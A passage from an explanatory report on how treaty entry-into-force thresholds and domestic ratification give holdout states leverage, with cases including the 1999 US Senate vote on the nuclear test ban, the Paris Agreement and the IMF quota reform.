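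The Democrats accepted, and on 1 October the Senate agreed unanimously to vote after 22 hours of debate, the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country* reports. Republicans disagreed about why the Democrats had agreed to a vote they would lose. Some thought the Democrats had not realized how many votes they lacked. Senator Slade Gorton believed they expected to win over enough Republicans or, failing that, to force a delay.

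Within a week both sides knew that the treaty would fail, and Clinton asked for a postponement. In Congressional Record's *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay* (1999), the senators asked to put off the decision until the next Congress. They included opponents of the treaty, such as the Republicans John Warner and Richard Lugar. Warner worried about the message an outright rejection would send abroad, according to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999).

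Because the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, it needed unanimous consent to change it. A single senator could therefore prevent a postponement, although it took 34 to defeat the treaty. Salon (1999) reported that the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, promised in writing that his party would not use a delay as a campaign issue, and that Lott spent much of the last day sounding out five conservative Republicans, including Helms. The attempt to postpone the vote failed. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and Byrd answered "present", leaving the treaty at least 18 votes short.

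Despite the vote, the Senate might have been persuaded to approve the treaty. According to an article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the 62 senators who wanted a delay included 24 Republicans, and only about a dozen senators were irreconcilably opposed to such treaties, far fewer than the 34 needed to block one. In 1997 the administration had won approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating nearly 30 conditions with Republican senators. These conditions concerned how the United States would interpret and apply the convention, so they required no concessions from other countries.

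No such bargaining preceded the test-ban vote. Blog for Iowa's *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2009), a reprinted article by test-ban campaigner Daryl Kimball, argues that senators had no time to discuss conditions that might have won over sceptics. Later history is less encouraging. Opponents said the ban would hamper efforts to modernize American weapons and that others could cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but neither he nor President Biden brought the treaty to a vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

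The Senate did not win better terms from other countries by rejecting the test ban. Negotiators had finished the text three years earlier and could not have changed it to suit American senators without reopening it for everyone else. A legislature that wants to influence a treaty's terms therefore has to state its demands before the text is finished, as the Senate did in 1997. By the time of the ratification vote, it can usually bargain only with its own government.

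### When tied hands help

Some of the best evidence for Schelling's conjecture comes from the European Union. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, studied the talks that produced the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, which all fifteen member states had to ratify. They compared the governments' positions with those of the parties that would vote on the treaty at home. Negotiators dropped about half the issues to avoid a failed ratification, and governments that faced harder ratification at home were better at removing proposals they disliked. However, blocking a proposal is easier than getting a new commitment from another country, which is what the Senate wanted from China.

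Case studies have been less favourable. In *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, Evans concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and seldom gained when they did. This is compatible with the Amsterdam result, because a government may benefit from a constraint it already has yet find it hard to create a convincing one during negotiations.

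The other side must believe the constraint is real. Suppose X does not know whether the largest cut Y can ratify is 6 or 10 per cent, and can make only one final proposal. Proposing 6 is safe and leaves X 2 points above its minimum of 4. Proposing 10 would leave it 6 points above, but fails if Y's limit is 6. X does better by proposing 6 only if it thinks the chance that Y's limit is 6 is more than two in three. A government with an accommodating legislature therefore has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of ratification, and the others have a reason to discount what it tells them.

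Public votes and a record of rejected treaties make the constraint easier to believe. *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* (2021) argues that the tactic works only if other states badly want a country in the treaty and that country can credibly point to a domestic veto. The United States meets both conditions more often than most countries. In Germany and South Africa, for example, parliament usually approves what the government has negotiated.

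Even so, the United States arguably met both conditions at Kyoto but did not get what the Senate wanted. The other countries must also be able to accept the terms that the legislature demands. In the example, X would ratify a cut of 5 per cent but not one of 3. Developing countries would not accept binding limits in 1997, so the Senate's firmness left no treaty that both they and the Senate would approve.

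Other governments' willingness to accommodate a legislature can change while the legislature's position stays the same. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Milkoreit notes that governments forcefully rejected a system of national pledges and reviews when it was proposed in 2009 but adopted one in 2015. She attributes the design partly to American domestic politics. The Senate had been a serious obstacle throughout, so its opposition alone cannot explain why other governments accepted such a system when they did.

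The tactic is also less effective if both sides use it. If X's ratifiers raise their minimum to 6 per cent while Y's maximum is 6 per cent, only one treaty remains possible, and if either side tightens its limit further, no treaty is possible.

A successful demand may not show that the constraint mattered, either. *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* suggests that the Obama administration itself wanted to avoid stricter duties for rich countries than for poor ones, and found the Senate's opposition a useful argument. To test the conjecture properly, a researcher would need to know what the government would have demanded without the legislative constraint, which negotiators have good reason to conceal.

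### Paying another country's legislature

When one leader controls ratification, as in Russia, other governments know whom to bargain with. A side payment aimed at a legislature has to win the votes of particular members, which a benefit to the country as a whole may not do. In Putnam's example, a trade concession that helps a product made in the district of a congressman who already supports free trade may win no votes, even if it is worth a great deal to the country. A smaller concession that helps an undecided member's district could be more effective.

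To target an inducement this well, foreign governments need to know which members are undecided and what would persuade them. Putnam found that the negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. Foreign governments also cannot offer a senator money, because that would be bribery. The president can offer a bridge or a dam, but a foreign government usually has to work through the president.

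The problem is worse when a treaty is many votes short. The test ban was at least 18 votes short, so winning over one senator would have achieved nothing unless at least 17 others also switched. Each senator could also have asked for as much as the last. Senators who promise support may also be replaced in an election before the treaty reaches a vote.

Foreigners may have nothing that the holdouts want. A senator who objects to international limits on American weapons, or who wants to deny the president a success, is unlikely to be moved by easier access to a foreign market. Only the other American party could offer a concession like Daschle's promise about campaign issues.

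Governments sometimes deal with ratifiers directly. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders about the terms of a loan and added long-term investment to its demands for austerity. The Communist Party supported the revised deal at first, but its support later collapsed because of internal divisions. Before the 1978 summit, Carter sent Byrd, then the Senate majority leader, to Bonn to convince the German chancellor that Congress would not accept an immediate end to oil price controls but could accept one by 1981.

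A government can also avoid the holdouts by changing who has to approve the agreement. American presidents can conclude some international agreements with a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or on their own authority. The negotiators in Paris kept national emission targets non-binding partly so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

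## The Paris Agreement's entry into force within a year

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which almost every country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, entered into force in less than eleven months, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. To enter into force, both treaties needed 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but they counted different emissions and imposed very different obligations on the countries that joined.

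### A share of the world's emissions

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had joined, as long as they accounted for at least 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol's threshold had counted only the carbon dioxide emissions of industrialized countries. Using the global total halved the American share, from 36.1 per cent to 17.9, and made China's the largest.

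UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists the official shares, based on the figures countries had reported by the Agreement's adoption on 12 December 2015. China has 20.09 per cent, the United States 17.89, the European Union's members 12.08, Russia 7.53, India 4.10 and Japan 3.79.

| Parties staying out | Share still available (%) | Slack | Who can block alone |
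|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45 | Nobody |
| United States | 82.1 | 27.1 | Nobody |
| China | 79.9 | 24.9 | Nobody |
| United States and China | 62.0 | 7.0 | Russia, and the European Union if it acts together |

China and the United States together accounted for 37.98 per cent of the emissions counted toward the threshold, too little to block the treaty if everyone else joined. A single refusal also could not give another party a veto. The American withdrawal in 2001 was enough to make Russia pivotal under Kyoto, but under Paris both the United States and China would have had to refuse. Russia's share would then have exceeded what could still be left out by only half a percentage point.

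The shares are rough, because countries had last reported for different years. China's figure was for 2005 and the United States' for 2013, and China's emissions grew a great deal between those years. For carbon dioxide alone in 2015, *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* (Pickering, McGee and colleagues, 2017) gives China 28 per cent and the United States 14. On these figures, the agreement could still have reached its 55 per cent threshold without either country, but only if the other countries that stayed out produced no more than 3 per cent of emissions.

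### From 1 per cent to 59 in five weeks

Small countries joined first. Down To Earth reported that the 24 parties that had ratified before September 2016 accounted for 1.08 per cent of emissions. On 3 September, the United States and China joined the agreement together. *U.S., China Formally Join Paris Agreement* (Harvey, 2016) reports that the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, travelled to Hangzhou, China, to receive their documents.

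| Date in 2016 | Who had just joined | Parties | Share of emissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 September | Mostly small countries | 24 | 1.08 |
| 3 September | United States and China | 26 | 39.06 |
| End of September | 35 more countries | 61 | 47.79 |
| 2 October | India | 62 | 51.89 |
| 5 October | European Union with seven of its members, Canada and others | 74 | 58.82 |

By the end of September enough countries had joined, but their combined share of global emissions was still too low. After India ratified, the Agreement was 3.11 percentage points short of the required 55 per cent. The seven EU members that deposited their ratifications on 5 October accounted for about 4.6 per cent of emissions, which was enough to meet the threshold. The Agreement entered into force on 4 November.

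The European Union could hardly have obtained concessions in return for ratifying. Canada and Australia together accounted for 3.41 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and WRI's *US and China Join Paris Agreement, Bringing it Much Closer* lists both among the countries that had promised to join that year. If the Europeans had held out for better terms, the Agreement would probably have entered into force without them before the end of the year.

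### What two rivals gain by joining together

An entry-into-force threshold can assure a state that it will not be bound unless its rival is. Article 21 could not give the United States and China this assurance, because the Agreement could enter into force without either of them. A clause requiring both to join would have done so, but it would also have let either country block entry into force. The two countries instead got the assurance by joining on the same day.

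Suppose each of two rivals gains 2 if both join and loses 1 if it joins alone, while a country that stays out gains 1 if its rival joins. Each then wants to join if the other does. If both were certain of this, either could safely go first. But a government may suspect that its rival would rather stay out, or that an election will change the rival's position, which makes going first risky. Ratifying jointly avoids this risk because neither has to go first.

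Joining on the same day does not help if the problem is free riding. If the country that stays out gained 3 instead of 1, each would want the other to join without it, and either would have a reason to leave later even if they joined together.

The joint step also removed the absence of the United States or China as a reason for other governments to wait. The Guardian Nigeria's *Paris climate change accord to enter into force November 4, 2016* (2016) credits the two countries with prompting others to finish their own procedures quickly.

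The timing fits, since 35 more countries joined within four weeks. But Ban had scheduled an event for new members on 21 September, and several large emitters had promised to join by the end of the year, so some of the 35 would have joined anyway. Pickering and colleagues point out that the United States had made climate deals with China and India before the Paris conference, so the ratification in Hangzhou continued an earlier exchange of assurances.

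### The race to be inside

The Agreement's members were due to hold their first meeting at the Marrakesh climate conference, which opened on 7 November, if the Agreement was in force by then. It would take effect thirty days after the threshold was met, so countries had until 7 October to reach it (EUbusiness, 2016). Those that had not joined could attend only as observers. Full participation was valuable because much of the detail of how the Agreement would work was still unsettled.

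The Agreement covered matters that were partly the European Union's responsibility and partly its members', so all 28 members had to ratify it as well as the Union itself. If the Union had waited for every national parliament, the slowest could have delayed its ratification, much as any listed state can delay the nuclear test ban treaty's entry into force. Poland was the main member resisting quick ratification, according to Macdonald (2016), in *EU States Agree U.N.'s 2015 Climate Deal Ratification*.

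On 30 September, environment ministers from all 28 EU countries agreed that the Union would go ahead with ratification. Members that were ready would ratify with it, and the rest would follow as soon as they could. *EU agrees to ratify Paris climate deal* (2016) attributes the haste to fears that the United States and China were leaving Europe behind.

The Union's own ratification added nothing to the share of emissions, since the official table counts the Union's emissions under its members. The decision mattered because it let the seven members that were ready join at once.

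When a treaty's threshold is demanding, the last state to join may be able to extract concessions. Waiting to join the Paris Agreement was instead a disadvantage, because it was going to take effect with or without any particular latecomer, and the states that had already joined would make the early decisions.

The American presidential election on 8 November was another reason to hurry, because the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, had promised to cancel American participation. Article 28 prevents a party from giving notice to leave until three years after the Agreement enters into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice. Entry into force before the next president took office therefore committed the United States to at least four years of membership.

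Without it, Trump could probably have revoked the American ratification in January 2017 as easily as Russia later revoked its ratification of the test ban. The October total without the United States was 41 per cent. Other countries could still have supplied the missing 14 points, because the rest of the European Union had 7.5, and Japan, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia and South Africa together had about 10. But entry into force would have taken longer, and some governments might have used the American reversal as an excuse to wait. Supporters of the Agreement therefore had a strong motive to bring it into force before the election, though this does not prove that the motive influenced any particular government.

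### The threshold or the light obligations

One way to separate the two explanations is to apply Kyoto's threshold to the countries that joined the Paris Agreement. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had all joined by mid-November 2016, and they account for 50 per cent of the emissions in Kyoto's table. Germany, which had also joined, accounts for more than the further 5 per cent needed. The Agreement would therefore have met Kyoto's threshold only a few weeks after it met its own.

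The wider total therefore explains little of the speed, but it did provide insurance against another Russian veto. If the United States had refused again, Kyoto's threshold would have given Russia that veto, and Article 21 would not. Russia did not join until 2019. Pickering and colleagues expected it to extract fewer concessions than it had under Kyoto, because the Agreement was already in force.

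The larger difference from Kyoto was that the United States was willing and able to ratify, largely because of what the Agreement required. Each country must prepare, report and maintain a target, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to achieve it. A compliance committee may help a country that falls behind but may not punish it. Kyoto's targets were binding, and a country that missed one had to make up the shortfall in the next period. Canada left Kyoto in 2011 rather than risk missing its target.

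These light duties let President Obama join without the Senate and made joining easy for other countries. By November 2017 the Agreement had more than 170 members, according to Climate Strategies, so about a hundred countries joined after the threshold was met, when their ratifications could no longer affect entry into force. If membership had required costly emissions cuts, many of them would have had a reason to stay out and free ride on the cuts of others.

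The threshold still shaped the final weeks, because it made the Marrakesh meeting a deadline and meant that no single country could delay the rest. But a threshold this easy to meet could not have persuaded an unwilling US Senate to accept binding emissions cuts. The agreement entered into force quickly mainly because its obligations did not include such cuts.

### The price of easy entry

Governments accepted weak commitments in exchange for quick and almost universal membership. The Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. If every country kept all its promises, the world would still warm by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under present policies, according to UN figures reported by Borenstein (2026) in *UN projections say world is losing ground*.

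A stricter treaty would not necessarily have achieved more. Kyoto was stricter, but it lost most of its effect when the United States withdrew, and the United States would probably not have joined a binding agreement in 2015.

The agreement was as easy to leave as it was to join, as Pickering and colleagues had warned, because a US president could do either alone. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017, nine months after the ceremony in Hangzhou, that the United States would withdraw, but Article 28 delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after a formal absence of 107 days.

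The second US withdrawal took less time because the three-year bar on giving notice, which ran from February 2021, had expired before Trump returned to office. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the United States left a year later (United Nations 2025). According to CFR, the only other countries outside the Agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen.

The United States is also leaving the 1992 climate convention on which the Agreement rests, with effect from 27 February 2027. It is the first country to do so, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. This could make a return to the Agreement harder, because only parties to the convention can join it. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin the convention based on that vote. Democratic members of Congress called for a return to the Agreement at the climate conference in Türkiye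 in November 2026, but one expected the United States to resume a leading role only under a Democratic president in 2029, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported.

### After the threshold is met

None of these departures threatened the Agreement's legal existence. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty stays in force even if its membership falls below the number required for its entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement has no such clause, unlike the 1948 Genocide Convention, which would lapse if departures left it with fewer than sixteen parties. In any case, the Paris Agreement's remaining members account for about 81 per cent of the emissions in the official table.

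This limits how far a threshold can prevent free riding. In the earlier example with a threshold of five, no state could gain by refusing to ratify. But once the treaty is in force, a state that leaves raises its gain from 2 to 4 as long as the others keep cutting, and the threshold does not deter it. Members must rely on other deterrents, such as a waiting period, trade penalties or the expectation that others would leave too.

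Article 28's waiting period for withdrawal is a weak constraint. It kept the United States formally in the Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, while his administration was dismantling the policies meant to meet the American emissions target. Some commentators argued that this was worse than an immediate withdrawal, since a hostile member could obstruct the Agreement's meetings.

### What a departure costs

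Researchers at the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, modelled what would happen if one country abandoned its target and the others kept theirs. Their paper, *Paris Agreement*, reports that full compliance would cut world carbon emissions by 25.4 per cent from the level otherwise expected. Without the United States, the cut would fall to 17.3 per cent.

The model also includes a knock-on effect, in which the other countries' cuts reduce demand for fossil fuels and make them cheaper, and a country outside the Agreement gains an advantage in industries that burn a lot of them. American emissions would rise by 9.5 per cent as a result. With both effects, an American exit removes 38.2 per cent of the global reduction. A Chinese exit removes 24.1 per cent, even though China has the larger share under Article 21, because the United States had promised a much deeper cut. A country's weight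 in the threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much of the global reduction would be lost if it left.

Anne Olhoff, lead author of the UN's 2026 emissions report, told Borenstein that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100. That figure reflects the policy change more than the legal exit, because the United States could have stayed in the Agreement and still missed its target.

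The effect on other countries is harder to estimate. After the United States refused to join Kyoto, Australia also stayed out, and Canada cited the American absence as one reason for leaving. Pickering and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Laurence Helfer, which found that only 3.5 per cent of multilateral treaties had lost any members between 1945 and 2004, but that those treaties had lost eight on average. Pickering and colleagues predicted that reluctant countries would instead stay in the Paris Agreement and do less.

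The first half of that prediction has held up, since no other country has left. The evidence on effort is mixed. In 2017 the European Union declined to raise its target to make up for the United States. But in 2025, according to the UN report, all the other large economies among the top twenty either cut their emissions or slowed the growth of their emissions, while American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist, still thinks the UN understates the American effect because other governments ease off when the United States does little. The Agreement makes this hard to detect, since a government that wants to do less can set itself an easier target.

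## What a wider set of treaties shows about threshold design

The Kyoto Protocol, the nuclear test ban and the Paris Agreement are well documented because a great deal depended on them and something unusual happened to each. These cases may therefore make it seem more common than it is for a threshold to give one state power over the rest. Data on many treaties can correct for this, but researchers have collected little on entry-into-force clauses.

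### How common each kind of threshold is

Diallo sorted 74 multilateral treaties into those that need only a set number of ratifications to enter into force and those that require particular states, or members of a particular group, to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the second, more demanding kind of clause. Such clauses were much more common in environmental, security and economic treaties, and all six trade agreements in her sample had one. Nearly all the security treaties with such a clause concerned nuclear weapons.

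Her explanation is that governments worry less about free riders in human rights treaties because a state suffers little material harm when another mistreats its own citizens. This is plausible, but she had expected human rights treaties to be among the most demanding and arrived at the explanation only after seeing the results. She also had to classify three treaties by judgement.

Treaties typically need only a small number of ratifications to enter into force. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list compiled by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, covers 50 treaties. The median requirement was 5 ratifications for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 20 for the other 21 treaties. The highest was 50, for the UN climate convention and the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants.

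### Higher thresholds and longer waits

Other things being equal, a treaty that needs more ratifications should take longer to get them. Across 255 environmental treaties opened between 1950 and 2000, the average treaty had 3 ratifications after one year, 12 after three years and 17 after five. At that pace, a treaty would reach a threshold of 5 within two years but would need more than five years to reach 20.

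The 50 treaties on the campaign group's list do not show this pattern. Among the 43 for which the list gives a waiting time, the median time to entry into force was about 2.6 years, both for treaties that needed at least twenty ratifications and for those that needed twelve or fewer. These figures use 1999 as the year the landmine convention entered into force, correcting the list's date of 2009. The most likely reason is that negotiators require many ratifications when they expect to get them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child needed twenty and entered into force in less than ten months.

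Thresholds also tend to vary with other things that affect delay. Spilker and Koubi studied the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties and found that precise obligations, strong enforcement and a domestic requirement for a legislative supermajority all deter ratification. If negotiators also choose stricter thresholds for stricter treaties, anyone who simply compares treaties will attribute to the threshold some delay that the obligations caused. Cole, Lake and Zissimos, in *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, therefore model the two choices together, with domestic lobbying influencing whether each country ratifies.

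The period in which a treaty was made also affects how quickly countries ratify it. According to American University's *A Beginner's Guide to Environmental Agreements*, the World Heritage Convention and the convention on trade in endangered species, both from the 1970s, took 16 years to pass 100 ratifications, while the Kyoto Protocol took five. Countries also influence one another. Research described by the Mershon Center at Ohio State University estimated that Russia would have had only a 40 per cent chance of signing the UN climate convention if the United States had not acted. A treaty may therefore gather ratifications quickly, whatever its threshold, because an influential country joined early.

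Failed treaties are also easily left out of the data. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) started with 1,998 environmental treaties and dropped 1,411 because important dates were missing. Poor record-keeping probably explains many of those gaps, but a treaty that never entered into force has no entry date to record. Such treaties are not rare. According to the UIA, an association that keeps records on international organizations, 10 of the 53 inter-American treaties held by one depositary were still not in force in July 1984.

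Thresholds may also speed up cooperation. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that they make ratification easier when states are unsure whether others will cooperate. *Before Ratification* argues that the need to secure entry into force can lead a state to change its policies before it ratifies, because the change makes others more likely to join. A simple comparison of waiting times would not show either effect.

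A better test would follow each treaty over time. Its obligations stay the same while the number of missing ratifications falls, so a researcher could see whether states speed up or delay ratification as the threshold approaches. The threshold's effect would still be hard to separate from the example set by states that had already joined.

### Seven treaties compared

The next table compares treaties with very different clauses. Waiting times run from the date each treaty was adopted or opened for signature.

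| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted or opened | Threshold met | In force | Years to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone) | All eligible states, among other conditions, but each ratifier can waive them for itself | Feb 1967 | Waived by the first members | Apr 1968, for two states | 1.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | Mar 1970 | 1.7 |
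| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | Jan 1993 | Oct 1996 | Apr 1997 | 4.3 |
| Ballast Water Convention | 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage | Feb 2004 | Sep 2016 | Sep 2017 | 13.6 |
| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 states with 40% of tonnage and enough recycling capacity | May 2009 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2025 | 16.1 |
| Doha Amendment (second round of Kyoto targets) | Three quarters of Kyoto's parties | Dec 2012 | Oct 2020 | Dec 2020 | 8.1 |
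| High Seas Treaty | Any 60 states | Sep 2023 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 2.3 |

The two shipping conventions, which have weighted thresholds, took longest to enter into force. Part of the wait came after the threshold was met, because governments gave shipowners another one or two years to prepare. The obligations were also expensive, since the ballast water rules required ships to install treatment equipment that was barely available in 2004. But the ballast water convention had more than enough countries by November 2015, so the tonnage condition alone accounts for at least the last ten months before its threshold was met.

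The Hong Kong Convention had an unusual condition for entry into force. The countries that joined had to have recycled, in their best recent year, ships equal to at least 3 per cent of their own combined fleet. If their fleets made up 40 per cent of world tonnage, their yards had to have handled 1.2 per cent of world tonnage in a year, rising to 1.8 per cent if their fleets made up 60 per cent. Each country that joined with many ships and no yards therefore made the condition harder to meet. A handful of countries, chiefly in South Asia, break up most of the world's ships, which gave them a strong bargaining position. In June 2023 Liberia supplied the missing tonnage and Bangladesh the missing yards. Norway had already paid for a project to improve safety in Bangladesh's yards, which may have made it easier for Bangladesh to join.

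The Doha Amendment was slow for a different reason. It needed 144 acceptances, but fewer than forty countries had targets under it, so most of the governments whose consent it needed had no targets to meet and little reason to hurry. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered. A demanding threshold can thus cause years of delay even if no state tries to exploit it.

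A simple count of ratifications does not guarantee speed either. Under *Article 36*, the UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers, needed ratification by any 35 states, and it took from 1997 to 2014 to enter into force. Too few states were willing to ratify, and a different kind of clause could not have changed that.

A threshold that counts only the number of ratifying states makes it hard for one state to demand concessions in exchange for the last ratification. When the High Seas Treaty reached its threshold of sixty, it had 145 signatures and 61 ratifications, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. More than eighty signatories had yet to ratify, and many of them could have replaced a state that demanded too much.

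### The International Monetary Fund and the US Congress

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of 128 agreements, concluded in its review of arms control that "the binding constraint is domestic politics". Domestic politics was also the binding constraint on a reform at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An American president wanted to ratify the reform, but Congress delayed it for years while the rest of the world waited.

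The IMF lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each member has a quota, which determines its contribution and most of its voting power. In December 2010 the members agreed to double the quotas, shift more than 6 per cent of quota shares towards emerging economies and other underrepresented members, and elect the whole executive board. They hoped to complete these changes by October 2012.

The change to the board required an amendment to the IMF's founding articles, which needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the total votes. A member with more than 15 per cent could therefore block the amendment alone. The United States had 16.74 per cent, while Japan, with the next largest share, had 6.23 per cent. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted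 by 21 January 2016. Without the United States, those members would have had 77.3 per cent. Even if every other member had accepted, the total would have been only 83.26 per cent.

The quota increase had a lower threshold, requiring consent from members with 70 per cent of all quotas, which the other members could have met without the United States. But the agreement made the increase conditional on the board amendment, so the United States could block the increase by blocking the amendment.

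The United States would have given up little by ratifying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), it would have moved about $56.7 billion of its commitments from a standby lending arrangement into its quota, leaving the total unchanged. It would also have kept more than 15 per cent of the votes, and therefore its veto. Opponents in Congress argued that the IMF already had enough money and that emerging economies might use their influence to support policies that rich countries disliked. Supporters replied that if these countries remained underrepresented, they might set up rival institutions. China and others did create new development banks in the following years, though they had several other reasons.

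The Obama administration asked for approval in three successive budgets. In spring 2014 the Senate included IMF funding in its version of an aid package for Ukraine, then removed it before passing the bill. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, as part of a large spending bill.

It attached conditions, the most important of which concerned a 2010 rule that had let the IMF make a very large loan to Greece despite doubts about whether Greece could repay its debts. Before the money could move, the Treasury had to certify that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek the rule's abolition. The IMF's board abolished the rule on 20 January 2016 (IMF 2016), and the reform took effect six days later, more than five years after members had agreed on it.

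Congress appears to have won this change by holding out, though the IMF might have made it anyway. The timing suggests that Congress at least hastened it, and the US Treasury (2016) reported that the board had acted "with active U.S. support". But IMF staff already favoured abolishing the rule, and the board had held a preliminary discussion in June 2014. Most of Congress's other conditions applied to the American government, which had to consult Congress about very large loans and write more reports.

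The other members could do little except wait. States that want a treaty can usually write another one among themselves, but an amendment to the IMF's articles binds every member, including those that reject it. That binding effect is also the best argument for the 85 per cent rule, which protects members from changes to their rights against their will. The argument is much weaker for a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

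### Designs that weaken a holdout

Negotiators can reduce holdout leverage when they draft a treaty, but each method gives something up.

The simplest threshold design names no states. Any 65 states could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force by ratifying it. When the sixty-fifth did so in October 1996, the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stockpiles, had not yet ratified. Both joined in 1997, but the clause did not ensure this. If they had stayed out, the members would have accepted inspections of their own chemical industries while most of the world's chemical weapons remained outside the ban.

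Requiring ratification by named states is less risky when those states are the treaty's sponsors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all of which wanted it. It did not require ratification by France or China, so it entered into force quickly, but those two nuclear powers stayed out for more than twenty years, until 1992.

A waiver clause lets states bypass a strict threshold without removing it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco was to enter into force only after every eligible state had ratified it and outside powers had accepted two protocols, but each ratifying country could waive these conditions for itself. Mexico and El Salvador did so, and the treaty took effect between them in 1968. A waiver bound only the country that made it, so it did not override more cautious governments. Proposals to waive the test-ban treaty's list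 of required ratifiers lack this advantage because that treaty does not allow each ratifier to waive the requirement for itself.

The drawback was uneven coverage. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified. For a quarter of a century, the treaty did not bind the two countries with the region's most advanced nuclear programmes.

Negotiators could also let the threshold fall with time, as the chairman of the test-ban talks proposed in 1996. A state that opposes the treaty could then delay it but not block it forever. In a model of votes that arrive over time, *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) derives a threshold for ending the vote early that falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer votes are still to come.

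States can see such a rule in advance, however, and may delay on purpose. In the five-state example, a cut costs 3 and gives every state 1. Suppose these gains recur each year and the threshold falls from five to four after the first year. If the fifth state ratifies at once, it gains 2 every year. If it refuses, it gains nothing in the first year and 4 in each later year, as long as the other four go ahead. By the end of the third year it has 8 instead of 6. A falling threshold makes it harder for one state to block the treaty, but it also rewards free-riding.

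Provisional application lets states start applying a treaty before the threshold is met. Governments allowed it for the Doha Amendment, and the European Union implemented its target through its own laws, so the eight-year wait mattered less than it might have. But states that already enjoy a treaty's benefits have less reason to ratify it. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining let countries take part provisionally until November 1998. The United States did so, and lost its provisional membership without ratifying. Provisional application can also cause problems at home, because a government may take on obligations that its legislature has not approved.

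Another option is to set a low threshold and bind only the states that consent, so that willing states can go ahead without the rest. Governments often face this choice when they amend a treaty. *Treaty amendment procedures* notes that some treaties let a state opt out of new obligations while others are more restrictive, and that analysts disagree about whether opting out protects small states or leaves too much power to those that object. When states can opt out, parties to the same treaty end up with different duties. Under the Stockholm Convention, for example, a ban on an additional chemical binds some members automatically, but binds Australia, China and India only if they ratify it. The Doha Amendment had the disadvantages of both approaches, since it needed consent from three quarters of the parties and still bound only those that accepted it.

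Finally, negotiators can reserve benefits for members, or for those that join early. Under the Paris Agreement, early members could take part in the first decisions. Trade is a stronger incentive. The organization that manages Atlantic tuna restricted imports from ships registered in non-member countries, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that reformed their fisheries and joined.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* tests this idea on 647 environmental agreements. Each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15 per cent more countries joining after entry into force, controlling for the agreement's length and age. In an analysis using an index of how restrictive each agreement was, the association remained positive but fell by almost half after controlling for the original members' total population. Countries may therefore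 have joined partly because the members' market was large. The data cover countries that joined after the treaty was in force, so they do not show whether trade restrictions help a treaty reach its threshold.

Reserved benefits work only if the members have something that outsiders want. A group of small economies cannot put much pressure on a large one by closing their markets to it. Exclusion can also hurt countries that want to join but cannot afford to comply, so a treaty that relies on it may need to pay for their equipment or training.

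## Holdouts in land assembly and sovereign debt restructuring

Property developers and indebted governments face holdouts far more often than treaty negotiators do, so researchers can compare hundreds of land sales or bonds instead of relying on a few famous cases. Land and debt markets also have remedies for holdouts that treaties mostly lack, which makes it easier to see what a treaty remedy would have to do.

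### Why owners want to sell last

Suppose a developer needs the plots of two houses to build a block of flats. Miceli and Segerson's *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (2011) models a developer who buys one plot at a time. Every sale is final, and each bargain splits the remaining gain equally.

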